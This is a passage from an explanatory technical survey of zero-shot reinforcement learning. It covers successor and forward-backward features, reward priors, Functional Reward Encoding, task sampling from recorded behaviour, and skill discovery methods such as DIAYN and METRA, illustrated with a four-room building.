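| Handling several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 | 8 |

One-step FB beat FB in most domains. The paper gives the average improvement as 24 percent in one place and as a factor of 1.4 in another, but the gains are very uneven, and much of the difference in raw scores comes from the quadruped. The last four domains all have goal-reaching tasks, and HILP did best or second best in each. Building in an assumption about goals seems to help when the tasks fit it, but the evidence is mixed. One-step FB did better than HILP when the two object-handling domains used images, and ICVF did best on the walker, whose tasks aren't about reaching places.

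### Features from the layout of the environment

Chandrasekar and Machado derive the features from the environment's dynamics. They use patterns called *Laplacian eigenvectors*, which a program can learn from recorded moves without rewards. The first pattern has the same value everywhere, the next changes slowly across the environment, and later ones vary more and more sharply. A weighted sum of all the patterns can express any reward on a finite set of states, but they keep only the first k, which they acknowledge imposes an inductive bias.

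For example, if the four rooms are in a row and the agent wanders at random between neighbours, the first two patterns are a constant and a slope from A to D. If rooms A and C give a reward of 1 and the others give 0, the best fit with these patterns is 0.75 in A, 0.60 in B, 0.40 in C and 0.25 in D. Going by this fit, an agent that can't use room A would choose B, which gives 0, over C, which gives 1.

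Chandrasekar and Machado bound the resulting error in the best values by

‖r‖ / ((1 − γ) √λₖ)

Here ‖r‖ measures how much the reward changes between states that the agent tends to move between, and λₖ grows from 0 towards at most 2 as the agent keeps more patterns. Smooth rewards therefore need few patterns. For the alternating reward in the row of rooms, with a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is about 23, which is too loose to be useful because no policy can earn more than 10 there.

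In tests with 50 patterns, these features did about as well as FB. Their average scores were 450 on a simulated cheetah, 509 on a quadruped and 582 on a walker, against 552, 470 and 584 for FB, and a statistical test found no significant difference. Longer codes stopped helping somewhere between 20 and 50 patterns. The quadruped did best with a single pattern, which tracked the height of its torso and so happened to suit all four of its tasks. Agents trained from scratch on individual tasks still scored substantially higher. The length of the code was only part of the problem in these tests, because extra patterns can express more rewards but also make the features and policies harder to learn.

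The *Laplacian Keyboard* gets around the limits of a single code by training a second policy to pick a new code every five steps. The agent can then string together behaviours that no single code would produce. In the light and warmth example, an agent that could try different weights would soon find that (1, 0) takes it to room A, even though the weights that best fit the reward send it to room B.

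With 50 patterns and 200,000 steps of practice on each task, the second policy improved on the single-code scores by an average of 26 percent for the quadruped and 72 percent for the walker, but not at all for the cheetah. It also earned more reward than an agent learning from scratch with the same amount of practice: 1.3 times as much for the cheetah, 2.0 times for the walker and 3.5 times for the quadruped. These gains require practice with the real reward, so the agent is no longer doing zero-shot reinforcement learning.

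### Whether capable agents must contain a model

A good model lets an agent pursue any goal. Richens and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the converse also holds, so an agent that can pursue many goals must contain a model. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, the dynamics never change, and the agent sees the whole state. They also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic and that, on every goal made of up to n successive conditions, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best policy.

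The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent can walk back out of the rooms, and door A leads to room A with an unknown probability and to C otherwise. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press the left switch, then go through door A ten times and end up in room A at most six times;
- press the right switch, then go through door A ten times and end up in room A more than six times.

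If the true probability is 0.7, the second option succeeds 65 percent of the time, so a competent agent presses the right switch. If the threshold is raised from six to seven, "at most seven" succeeds 62 percent of the time, and the agent changes to the left switch. The threshold at which it changes shows that the door works about seven times in ten. Anyone who can set the agent's goals can estimate every transition probability this way, without looking inside the agent.

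A less competent agent may take the worse bet when the two are close, which makes the estimate less precise. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a transition probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this error bound is about 0.1 for goals with 51 conditions and 0.01 for goals with 5,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy must contain a model accurate to 0.1 if it can do this for goals with 501 conditions. But for an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the error with 51 conditions and δ = 0.1 can be nearly 0.007, several times the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about a rare accident.

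We can't infer any probabilities from how an agent pursues goals that concern only the next step. An agent whose goal is to be in A next should use the faulty door whether it works 51 percent of the time or 99 percent, provided no other door is better. For the same reason, the lookup table that matches four codes to four doors does well on every goal-reaching reward in the building without containing the probabilities that a planner would need.

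Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But as the agents became able to handle longer goals, the average error of the extracted model still fell at roughly the rate the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough.

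The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a model but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, not that the agent consults a model when it acts or plans with one. The result also doesn't free designers from thinking about tasks, because it assumes an agent that is already competent at a demanding set of goals. The proof needs only a small part of that set, so Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a few well-chosen simple tasks could, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge for any task. Designers would still have to choose those tasks so that together they involve every transition.

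No agent can meet the theorem's conditions in a world too complex to model accurately. An agent can still be good at some goals, and those goals determine which parts of the dynamics it has to know. With limited capacity, it could learn all about the doors and nothing about the 20 lamps, or the reverse. Neither choice is better without an assumption about future tasks.

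## Choosing a prior over reward functions

A designer who can't predict future tasks might look for a reward prior that favours none of them. Ollivier proposes several candidates, hoping that priors with so few built-in assumptions will cover whatever tasks people later set. When the task code is short, training on these priors can produce very different agents, even though each prior looks neutral.

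### Candidates for a neutral prior

Ollivier defines his priors using ρ(s), the share of the recorded training data that comes from state s.

- *White noise* draws a reward for each state independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ(s).
- *Smooth rewards*, which he calls the Dirichlet prior, also come from a normal distribution, but states that follow each other in the data tend to have similar rewards.
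- *Single goals* are goal-reaching rewards. The prior picks state s with probability ρ(s) and puts a reward of 1/ρ(s) there.
- *Scattered goals* are several such rewards added together, each multiplied by a random weight that can be negative.

Under the smooth prior, the probability of a reward function r is proportional to

exp(−½ [average of (r(s) − r(s′))² + α × average of r(s)²])

The averages run over the recorded moves from a state s to the next state s′, and the designer chooses the positive number α. The first average makes large jumps in reward unlikely. Without this average and with α = 1, the formula gives white noise.

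For example, suppose the four rooms are in a row, the data come from an agent moving at random between neighbouring rooms, and α = 1. The reward in A then has a correlation of 0.51 with the reward in B, 0.22 with C and 0.11 with D. Under a white-noise prior, all three correlations are 0.

Scattered goals lie between single goals and white noise. If the designer draws the weights from a normal distribution and scales the total suitably, the result approaches white noise as the number of goals grows.

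None of these priors is neutral in every respect. The white-noise prior occasionally produces a task close to "anywhere but C", which the single-goal prior never does. The priors also depend on how the data was collected. If A appears nine times as often as D in the recordings, then under the single-goal prior A is nine times as likely to be the goal, and its reward is a ninth as large as D's.

Using ρ removes part of a problem with worst-case search, where describing room D as two half-rooms made the agent spend more time there. If each room supplies a quarter of the data, the single-goal prior puts the goal in D a quarter of the time, however many parts D is divided into. Under white noise, each half of D gets a reward with variance 8 instead of 4, and the average of the two halves still has variance 4. But an agent that knows both rewards can stand in the better half, where its expected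 reward is 1.6 per step, compared with 0 in D before the split. The finer description therefore still makes D more attractive.

### What successor features assume

With successor features, an agent reduces a reward function to a few weights, one per feature, and follows the policy for the weighted sum of the features. Ollivier proves that this is the best use of those weights on average if rewards are white noise.

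The best policy for a code is optimal for the average of the rewards that share it, so it is enough to find that average. The reward functions with the same weights form a flat slice through the space of all reward functions. Restricted to that slice, white noise is still a normal distribution, and its mean is the reward function with the smallest average r(s)². That function is the weighted sum of the features, because any other reward function with the same weights adds a part orthogonal to the features, which increases the average of r(s)².

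In the light and warmth example, a reward of 1 in A and C gave fitted weights of about 0.58 each, so the agent went to B and earned nothing. But a reward of 1.67 in B and nothing elsewhere produces the same weights, as do infinitely many other reward functions. Under a white noise prior, the reward functions that produce these weights average 0.58 in A and C, 0.70 in B and 0 in D, so B is the right choice on average given only the weights.

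The best policy for a given set of weights can depend on the prior. If the reward is in room D alone, both weights are 0, because D has neither light nor warmth. Under the white-noise prior, weights of (0, 0) give every room an expected reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Under the single-goal prior, the reward must be in D, because each of the other rooms produces different weights. An agent trained on single goals could therefore learn to go straight to D.

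Ollivier extends the result to the smooth prior, but the formula for the weights changes. The new formula compares changes in reward from one step to the next with changes in the features, so the agent needs to know the rewards of successive states, which a user may not supply.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fitting the weights by least squares works well on benchmark tasks. Least squares counts every sampled state equally, so when only a few states have high rewards, the many low-reward states dominate the fit. The fitted reward can then be too low where the agent should go.

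Tu and colleagues prove that the agent's loss is at most the largest error in the fitted reward multiplied by the total difference between how often the agent and the best policy visit each state. A poor fit is therefore harmless if the agent still visits states as often as the best policy does. Their method starts from the least-squares weights and sorts the sampled states into high-reward and low-reward groups. It then adjusts the weights to push the two groups' fitted rewards apart, with a penalty for moving far from the original fit.

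The method raised the average success rate on OGBench, a set of robot tasks, for all five kinds of features tested. In one medium-sized maze, the success rate of forward-backward agents rose from 77.5 to 88.8 percent. Some results got worse, and in one large maze the same agents fell from 51.5 to 45.7 percent. The method also improved results on 18 of 20 tasks in a second benchmark and 42 of 45 in a third.

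The test rewards probably don't resemble white noise, but these results can't establish that. Ollivier's theorem specifies which policy to run for given weights. It doesn't show that least squares is the best way to choose the weights when the agent has more information about the reward. Even under white noise, an agent that observes rewards of 1 in A and C could do better by choosing the weights (1, 0), which take it to A. Tu and colleagues' method wouldn't find those weights, because A and C are mirror images in this example and the adjustment keeps their weights equal.

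### The agent that compares two rooms

Ollivier's hardest case for his own approach is an agent that can go to any state and stay there, but has only one feature, so its task code is a single number. Under any prior based on a normal distribution, the best such agent compares the rewards in two states, goes to the one with the higher reward, and ignores every other state.

We can check this in the building with four doors. Let each room's reward be an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The feature gives each room a number φ, scaled so that the squares of the four numbers add up to 1. The task code is then

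z = φ(A) r(A) + φ(B) r(B) + φ(C) r(C) + φ(D) r(D)

Given z, the expected reward in room s is z φ(s). If z is positive, the agent should go to the room with the highest φ, and if z is negative, to the room with the lowest. Averaged over all z, the positive part of z is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and so is the size of the negative part. The agent's expected reward per step, once it is in a room, is therefore

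0.399 × (highest φ − lowest φ)

The squares of the φ values must add up to 1, so the gap is widest when one room has φ = 1/√2, another has −1/√2, and the rest have 0. This feature measures the reward in one room minus the reward in another, and it gives a gap of √2 and an expected reward of 0.564. Comparing two pairs of rooms uses information from the whole building, but the gap is only 1 and the expected reward falls to 0.399, because the feature identifies the pair with the higher total reward but not the better room within it.

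The next table adds another prior, in which one randomly chosen room has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. In each case the agent uses the best policy for its code under that prior.

| What the task code records | Independent normal rewards | One goal worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in A minus reward in B | 0.564 | 0.75 |
| Rewards in A and B minus rewards in C and D | 0.399 | 0.5 |
| Reward in A, plus 2 × B, 3 × C and 4 × D | 0.219 | 1 |
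| All four rewards separately | 1.03 | 1 |

The third code identifies the room exactly when there is a single goal, taking the value 1, 2, 3 or 4, but it is the worst of the three single-number codes when rewards are normal. A designer who can use only one number therefore has to know which kind of task to expect.

Making the rewards smoother doesn't remove the two-state result, but it affects which two states are best. In the row of rooms with the smooth prior, if the agent can go directly to any room, comparing A with D earns about 1.5 times as much as comparing A with B. Neighbouring rooms tend to have similar rewards, so there is less to gain by choosing between them. (Rewards at the ends of the row also vary more under this prior.)

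Ollivier describes how training would produce such a narrow feature. The policy for a positive code goes wherever the feature is highest, and training then raises the feature in the states this policy visits. For a negative code, the policy goes wherever the feature is lowest, and training lowers it there. Small initial differences grow until only two states matter.

Few designers would want an agent that never looks at half the building. Ollivier replies that this agent correctly solves the problem they set, so if they dislike the result, their prior must differ from the tasks they have in mind. This seems right but incomplete. A designer who expected people to ask for C or D would not have chosen a prior under which the agent can safely ignore those rooms. But the short code is also a cause, since with a code of four numbers the agent reaches the full 1.03 under the same prior.

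He mainly suggests mixing priors. This is easy to do because the objective is an average over reward functions, so a program can alternate between training on white noise and training on goals. He says it is unclear how much mixing would help, and he offers algorithms for it but no experiments. Under white noise, his penalty for variance across reward functions would encourage the agent to spread its time over more states instead of concentrating on one.

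### How much the dynamics decide

The two-state result limits Ollivier's claim that the dynamics can make up for an uninformative prior, but the claim is true in many cases. Suppose room A contains ten alcoves, and an agent that enters has to walk round them in a fixed loop. Under white noise the ten rewards are unrelated, but the agent can't visit one alcove without the others, so it needs only one number, their combined reward. It can learn from the dynamics alone that this number is enough.

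Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, gives a more general argument about agents that stay close to a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. Designers often want this when an agent learns only from recorded data, because its estimates are unreliable for behaviour that the data doesn't contain. For these agents, the same features give the highest average return whether the prior over reward functions is white noise, single goals or scattered goals.

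The best features depend on how the reference policy moves through the environment. In a deterministic environment with a discount factor close to 1, they capture rewards that vary over long distances, and a designer can compute them from a combination of two tables. One table lists the discounted visits that the policy makes from each state to every other, and the other lists the same quantities with time running backwards. With a discount factor close to 0, the best features capture rewards that vary over short distances.

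Such different priors agree because, for an agent that stays close to its reference policy, the gain from a task depends, to a first approximation, only on squares and products of rewards. Suppose each of the four rooms supplies a quarter of the data. Under the white-noise prior, each room's squared reward averages 4, and the product of two rooms' rewards averages 0. Under the single-goal prior, each room has a reward of 4 a quarter of the time, so its squared reward also averages 4, and the product is always 0 because only one room has a reward at a time. An agent that stays close to its reference policy can't gain from the remaining differences between the two priors, but an agent that moves freely can, as the table of task codes shows.

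Ollivier's claim is strongest for cautious agents. Even for them, a smooth prior changes the average products and would generally require different features. He also says it isn't clear how far the approximation extends in practice, and he doesn't provide an algorithm for learning the best features. At the other extreme, when the agent can go to any room and stay there, we can tell from the dynamics that only the rooms matter, but not which two to compare.

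Experiments also suggest that dynamics are a good source of features. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) compared many ways of building features. Forward-backward representations, which learn features by predicting which states the agent will visit, did best overall. Among the features tested with successor features, only Laplacian eigenvectors, which also come from the dynamics, worked reliably. Features that just described the state could fail, even reasonable ones such as map coordinates.

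In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues trained a network to predict its own summary of the state after each move, with an extra term to keep the summary's features from duplicating one another. This simple method matched or beat more complicated ones, and it still worked on data that covered little of the environment, where earlier methods did poorly.

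These results support learning features from dynamics. But a set of features can represent many rewards, and the designer still has to choose which feature weights to train on.

### Functional Reward Encoding

Frans and colleagues made the choice of prior explicit in *Functional Reward Encoding* (FRE), the method behind their agent that learns its task from 32 labelled states. They wrote down a distribution of reward functions, then trained one network to recognise tasks from examples and, in a second stage, another to perform them.

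1. The program draws a reward function from the prior and looks up its value in 32 states from the recorded data. An *encoder* network reads these 32 pairs, in no particular order, and produces a task code.
2. A *decoder* network receives the code and a different state, and predicts the reward there. The program adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error, with a small penalty on the amount of information in the code.
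3. Once the encoder is good enough, the program freezes it. It continues to draw reward functions and encode them, and now trains a policy to earn each reward, given its code.

The first two steps belong to the first stage. Frans and colleagues found it important to freeze the encoder before training the policy, because otherwise the meaning of each code would keep changing while the policy learned to use it.

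The decoder's predictions for states not given to the encoder depend on the prior. If the encoder receives rewards of 0 for rooms A and B, a decoder trained only on single goals worth 1 will predict 0.5 for each of C and D, while the best prediction for a decoder trained only on white noise is 0 for both.

Di Ventura and colleagues call FRE a direct method because it learns the best values for each sampled reward function, instead of predicting visits and combining them with a reward later. The code also doesn't have to be a set of weights on fixed features, so the encoder could in principle give "A or C" its own code, which isn't possible with two weights on light and warmth.

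For their prior, Frans and colleagues mixed three kinds of reward function in equal shares:

- goals, with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a particular state;
- random linear functions, which add up the numbers that describe the state (such as positions and speeds of joints) after multiplying each by a random weight;
- small neural networks with random weights, which produce more complicated patterns.

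Many smaller decisions went into this mixture. The program set each weight in a linear function to zero with a probability of 0.9, to favour simple tasks. Half the goals were states that came later in the same recording, a fifth were the current state, and the rest came from anywhere in the data. In the maze experiments, Frans and colleagues left the robot's position out of the linear functions because its large values made training unstable. During training, they also always included the goal itself among the 32 examples for that goal, since a random sample would usually miss it.

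#### What FRE achieved in 2024

Frans and colleagues tested FRE on a simulated ant in a maze, a walker and a cheetah from the ExORL benchmark, and a robot arm in a kitchen. Scores run from 0 to 100. FRE used 32 labelled states per task, while the forward-backward and successor-feature agents used 5,120.

| Test | FRE | Forward-backward | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, all tasks | 52.8 | 25.8 | 11.8 |
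| Walker, reaching goals | 94 | 58 | 100 |
| Cheetah, reaching goals | 58 | 1 | 0 |
| Walker, target velocities | 34 | 64 | 38 |
| Cheetah, target velocities | 20 | 51 | 25 |
| Kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| Overall | 57 | 24 | 18 |

FRE had a large overall lead, but most of it came from only some of the tests. The overall score weights the maze, the kitchen, and the two ExORL robots combined equally. Without the kitchen, where the other methods scored almost nothing, FRE would lead forward-backward by about 52 to 35. FRE did clearly worse than forward-backward on velocity tasks, even though Frans and colleagues had given its encoder extra measurements, including speed, because the test rewards depended on them. Adding these measurements was reasonable, but it required knowing something about the tasks in advance.

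The comparison also can't show how much of FRE's lead came from the prior, because FRE used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the other two methods and computed the task code differently. An agent trained only to reach goals, with FRE's algorithm, scored 59 in the kitchen and 100 on the cheetah's goals. That suggests the algorithm, or the focus on goals, explains much of the gap on those tests.

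A second experiment gives better evidence about priors because it changed only the prior. Frans and colleagues trained FRE in the ant maze on every combination of their three kinds of reward function, with the same total training for each combination. An agent trained on all three kinds therefore got a third as much training on goals as one trained on goals alone.

| Training rewards | Reaching goals | Moving in a direction | Average over all four kinds of test |
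|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 66.0 | 6.6 | 26.1 |
| Linear functions | 6.0 | 55.5 | 31.6 |
| Random networks | 24.0 | −6.6 | 25.3 |
| Linear functions and networks | 8.0 | 47.9 | 32.3 |
| Goals and networks | 52.0 | 5.1 | 33.8 |
| Goals and linear functions | 54.0 | 67.1 | 46.9 |
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 47.3 |

Agents may do well simply on tests that resemble their training. This explanation fits the results of Frans and colleagues at least as well as their broader conclusion that performance improves as the training rewards become more diverse. A reward for moving in a given direction is close to a linear function of the robot's velocity, and every agent trained on linear functions did well on that test, while agents trained without them failed. Adding goals to linear functions raised the average by 15 points, but also adding random networks raised it by only 0.4 more, far less than the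 variation between training runs.

However, the agent trained only on goals was the best at reaching them, scoring 17 points higher on that test than the agent trained on all three kinds of task. With a fixed amount of training, an agent that practises more kinds of task gets less practice at each.

Frans and colleagues admit that their prior is ad hoc and say it is unclear whether any choice is best in general. They suggest adding more specific reward functions when a designer knows something about the tasks, such as functions that depend only on position or velocity.

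### Taking training tasks from recorded behaviour

Methods based on successor features usually draw task codes at random instead of writing down reward functions. The standard approach is to treat every direction in the space of codes as equally likely. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue that this wastes most of the training.

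Suppose the code z is a unit vector with d entries, and the reward is the sum of the features weighted by z. To learn which policy is better for a given task, the agent has to detect differences between the policies' returns. Bendib and colleagues prove that the variance of returns across policies, averaged over all directions of z, equals 1/d times the total variance of the policies' discounted feature totals.

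The proof uses the fact that if z points in a random direction, its squared component along any fixed direction averages 1/d. Suppose four features capture all the differences between policies, and the designer adds 96 features that are the same whatever the agent does. The total variance stays the same while d rises from 4 to 100, so the variance of returns on a typical task falls by a factor of 25, and the typical gap between a good policy and a bad one shrinks by a factor of five.

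A smaller gap is a problem if training errors don't shrink with it. Bendib and colleagues argue that the errors then swamp the differences the agent needs to learn from. The gap's size alone isn't a problem, because multiplying every reward by five would restore the gap without changing any task.

Their remedy is to take training tasks from the recorded data:

1. Cut about 10,000 stretches of random length out of the recordings.
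2. For each stretch, add up the discounted features of the states along it and scale the result to length 1. This gives a task code, and no other code of that length gives the stretch a higher return.
3. Fit a smooth distribution to these codes, made of a number of overlapping bell curves. About 20 were enough.
4. Train the policy on codes drawn from this distribution, leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

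The recorded stretch can show the task done badly. Clumsy forward movement can still produce a code that rewards moving forward, and the policy can learn to move forward better than the recording does.

Bendib and colleagues tried this with several kinds of features on the cheetah, walker and quadruped, with four test tasks for each robot. Scores rose by about 20 percent on average. Their method did better than uniform sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as well in the other two.

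| Source of training tasks | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions equally likely | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole recordings | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Short stretches, used directly | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Distribution fitted to short stretches | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Whole recordings worked badly for the quadruped, which has trouble recovering once it falls. Most of a recording may therefore show the robot lying on the ground, and the resulting code rewards lying there. Short stretches can isolate the useful parts, and the fitted distribution adds tasks in between them.

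The advantage grew with the length of the code. With codes of 750 or 1,000 numbers, agents trained on uniform codes almost completely failed on the cheetah and walker, while agents trained on codes from the recordings stayed fairly stable. Both used the same features, so the failure must depend on the choice of training tasks as well as the length of the codes.

Bendib and colleagues kept the backward features from the original forward-backward method and trained a new policy on weighted sums of them, as Ollivier had recommended on the basis of his white-noise result. They found this worked slightly better than the original method, probably because the features no longer changed while the policy was learning.

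They also tried mixing uniform codes back in. Scores generally fell as the share of uniform codes rose, especially for the cheetah and walker. This result is compatible with Ollivier's advice to mix priors and with the success of Frans and colleagues' mixture. In the ant maze, adding linear functions to goals gave the agent practice on a kind of task that it later faced, whereas uniform codes mostly reduced practice on the kinds of task in the test, such as running and jumping.

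Recorded behaviour is also a biased source of tasks. In the light and warmth example, a stretch in A gives the code (1, 0), one in C gives (0, 1), and one in B gives about (0.71, 0.71). None of these codes has a negative weight, so an agent trained on them never practises avoiding light or warmth. A user who dislikes both would want the agent to go to D, but a stretch in D gives (0, 0), which has no direction and so produces no task. The problem is less severe in practice because learned features can take negative values. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of it, in which possible behaviour may get too little weight because it is rare in the recordings.

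Much therefore depends on who or what produced the recordings. In the main experiments, they came from an exploration program that sought out unfamiliar states, so they contained a wide range of movements. The tests all rewarded ordinary locomotion, such as walking and running. Recordings from a delivery robot that had spent a year going to A would suggest very different tasks. They might show that the other doors open, but they would not show whether anyone will want the robot to use them. That information has to come from people, or from language models trained on what people have written.

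## Learning skills with no reward at all

*Skill discovery* tries to avoid using a reward prior. The agent explores with no task reward or list of tasks, and learns a set of policies, called *skills*, that behave differently from one another. When the agent is later given a task, it can run the skill that gets the most reward, train that skill further, or run several skills in sequence.

The designer still has to define what it means for two policies to behave differently. Many methods count two skills as different if an observer can tell from the agent's states alone which one it is running.

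### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, turned this test into a method called DIAYN, which Gupta and colleagues later used to generate training tasks. It relies on the *mutual information* between the states S and the skills Z:

I(S; Z) = average of log( p(z | s) / p(z) )

Here p(z) is the probability of skill z before the observer sees anything, and p(z | s) is its probability after the observer sees state s. The average is over all skills and the states each one visits. If the states give no information about the skill, the ratio is always 1 and the mutual information is 0. With base-2 logarithms, mutual information is measured in bits.

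Suppose the agent in the building with four doors has four equally likely skills.

| What the four skills do | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| All go to A | 0 |
| Two go to A and two to B | 0.9 |
| Two go to A, one to B and one to C | 1.35 |
| One goes to each room | 1.8 |

In the last row, when the observer sees the agent in a room, the probability of one skill rises from 1/4 to 1, a gain of 2 bits. The agent spends 10 percent of its discounted time in the hall, where the observer learns nothing, so the total is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits. With eight skills the best total is still 1.8 bits, because the extra four can only copy the first four.

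To learn such skills, DIAYN repeats these steps:

1. Draw a skill z, with every skill equally likely, and follow its policy for a whole episode.
2. In each state, give the agent a reward of log q(z | s) − log p(z). Here q is the guess of a network called the *discriminator*, which tries to identify the skill from the state.
3. Adjust the policy to earn more of this reward, with a small bonus for acting at random.
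4. Adjust the discriminator to guess better.

The agent does train on rewards, one function per skill, but the program generates these functions during training. The agent also gets a bonus for acting randomly, because even a tiny difference in the states two skills visit is enough to tell them apart. If each skill acts partly at random, the skills have to visit states that are further apart to remain recognisable.

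DIAYN also samples every skill with equal probability throughout training. An earlier method learned these probabilities and soon sampled only a handful of skills, because it chose the more distinctive skills more often and only the skills it chose could improve.

With DIAYN, simulated robots learned to run forwards and backwards, hop, flip and fall over. A four-legged ant learned to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line.

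### Skills as corners

In their 2021 analysis of skill discovery, Eysenbach and colleagues address whether a large enough set of skills would contain the best policy for every reward. They treat each policy's occupancy measure as a point in space. An agent that can achieve two occupancy measures can also achieve any point on the line between them, by tossing a weighted coin at the start and following one policy or the other. The achievable points therefore form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. For the building with four doors, the polytope has one corner per door, and the policy that tosses a fair coin between A and B sits halfway along an edge.

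The return is the inner product of the occupancies and the rewards, up to a constant factor. It therefore rises steadily in one direction across the polytope and is always highest at a corner, though other points may tie. Every corner is also the best point for some reward function. A set of skills that included every corner would contain an optimal policy for any reward on states, but Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no practical algorithm that finds such a set.

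Skills that maximise mutual information do lie at corners. The mutual information equals the average *divergence* of each skill's occupancy d from the average occupancy d̄ of all the skills, where

D(d ‖ d̄) = Σₛ d(s) log( d(s) / d̄(s) )

Suppose a skill goes to state A or state B depending on a coin toss. We can replace it with two skills, one that goes to A and one that goes to B, each used half as often as the original. The average occupancy stays the same, but an observer who sees the agent in A or B now learns more about which skill it is using. Any skill that isn't at a corner of the set of achievable occupancies can therefore always be improved on, and every skill that remains is optimal for some reward function.

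The skills may still miss most of the corners. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that all the skills in the best set have the same divergence from the average occupancy, and that no achievable policy has a larger one. With |S| states, the average occupancy has |S| − 1 unknowns, because its shares must add up to 1, and the common divergence is one more. Each distinct skill adds an equation, and a system with more equations than unknowns has no solution barring a coincidence, so there are usually at most |S| distinct skills. There can be as many as |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, there can be about a million corners, but usually at most ten distinct skills.

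The paper also describes a three-state environment in which only two distinct skills emerge. An example with three unreliable doors shows how this can happen. The table leaves out the hall, which every policy visits equally.

| Door | Leads to A | Leads to B | Leads to C | Divergence from the average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.06 |

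The best skills are doors 1 and 2, each used half the time, which gives 0.45 bits. Using all three doors equally would lower the total to 0.31 bits. If the designer insists on three equally likely skills, the agent does better by using door 1 for two of them, which gives 0.40 bits. But if somebody later rewards room C, door 3 is the best choice, with a return of 1.8 compared with 0.9 for the others.

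Learning a policy for every possible goal state doesn't solve this problem either, as the 2021 analysis shows with another example. Door 1 leads to room A half the time, door 2 leads to room B half the time, and both otherwise lead to room C. Door 3 leads to A 45 percent of the time and to B 45 percent of the time. It is never the best way to reach one particular room, but it is the best choice for someone who would be happy with either A or B, because it leads to one of them 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for each of the other doors.

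### The best starting point for the worst reward

The agent can also use its skills as a starting point for further learning. Suppose it begins with occupancy d₀, learns the reward, and moves to a new occupancy d′. Eysenbach and colleagues define the cost of this as

regret of d′ + D(d′ ‖ d₀)

where they multiply the regret by 1 − γ. The agent picks the d′ with the lowest cost, and an adversary picks the reward function that makes this lowest cost as high as possible. Their theorem is that the best d₀ is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information, and that the worst-case cost then equals the mutual information.

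The adversary can make rewards so large that any regret outweighs the penalty for changing the policy. The agent then has to move all the way to the corner that is best for the chosen reward, and its penalty is the divergence of that corner from d₀. The adversary will choose the reward whose best corner is furthest from d₀, so the designer wants the d₀ whose furthest corner is as close as possible. This d₀ is the average occupancy of the skills, by a standard result in information theory.

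In the original building, the best starting policy picks each of the four doors with equal probability. An untrained agent that chooses at random already does this, so by the theorem it needs no pretraining. In larger environments, random actions rarely produce the right occupancy, so pretraining matters more.

The adaptation step is highly idealised. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the agent can move directly to a new occupancy, regardless of how it would collect data or which network weights must change. With the three unreliable doors, the best starting policy uses doors 1 and 2 equally and never opens door 3. If the reward is in C, moving to door 3 adds a divergence of only 0.06 bits, so the change is easy by this measure. But a real agent that never tries door 3 gets no data about where it leads, and may never make the change.

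The published proof also allows d′ to be a distribution that no policy can produce, such as one that spends no time in the hall. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the argument from very large rewards uses only achievable policies. The dependence on large rewards matters more in practice, because if the rewards are small, the agent may do best by this measure to keep its old policy and accept the regret.

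### A robot that twitches one joint

Suppose a robot has 16 skills and a joint that it can hold at 16 clearly different angles. It could stay in place and use a different angle for each skill. If setting the joint takes one step, the mutual information with a discount factor of 0.9 is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 bits. The robot could instead walk to a different room for each skill, with all 16 rooms ten steps away down the same corridor. The observer can't tell which skill is in use until the robot arrives, so the mutual information is only 0.9¹⁰ × 4, or about 1.4 bits. DIAYN's measure therefore ranks the joint-angle skills above the room-reaching skills.

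The bonus for random actions would help if the angles were so close together that small random movements made them hard to tell apart, but here they are far apart. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) report that methods based on mutual information often end up with simple, static behaviours. They attribute this to mutual information itself, which depends on whether an observer can tell skills apart, not on how far apart the skills are.

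A designer can fix this by hiding the joint from the discriminator. Eysenbach and colleagues did something similar in 2018 by letting the discriminator see only the position of the ant's centre of mass. The ant then did better at a task that required walking to a series of points. They describe this as a way of adding prior knowledge about which skills will be useful, which is an assumption about goals. Training a robot this way would not encourage it to learn separate skills for waving and standing still, because its centre of mass might hardly move during either.

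### Counting distance in time steps

Park and colleagues keep the whole state but change what counts as different. METRA learns a function φ that turns each state into a short list of numbers, with the constraint that a single step can never move φ by more than 1. For skill z, the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

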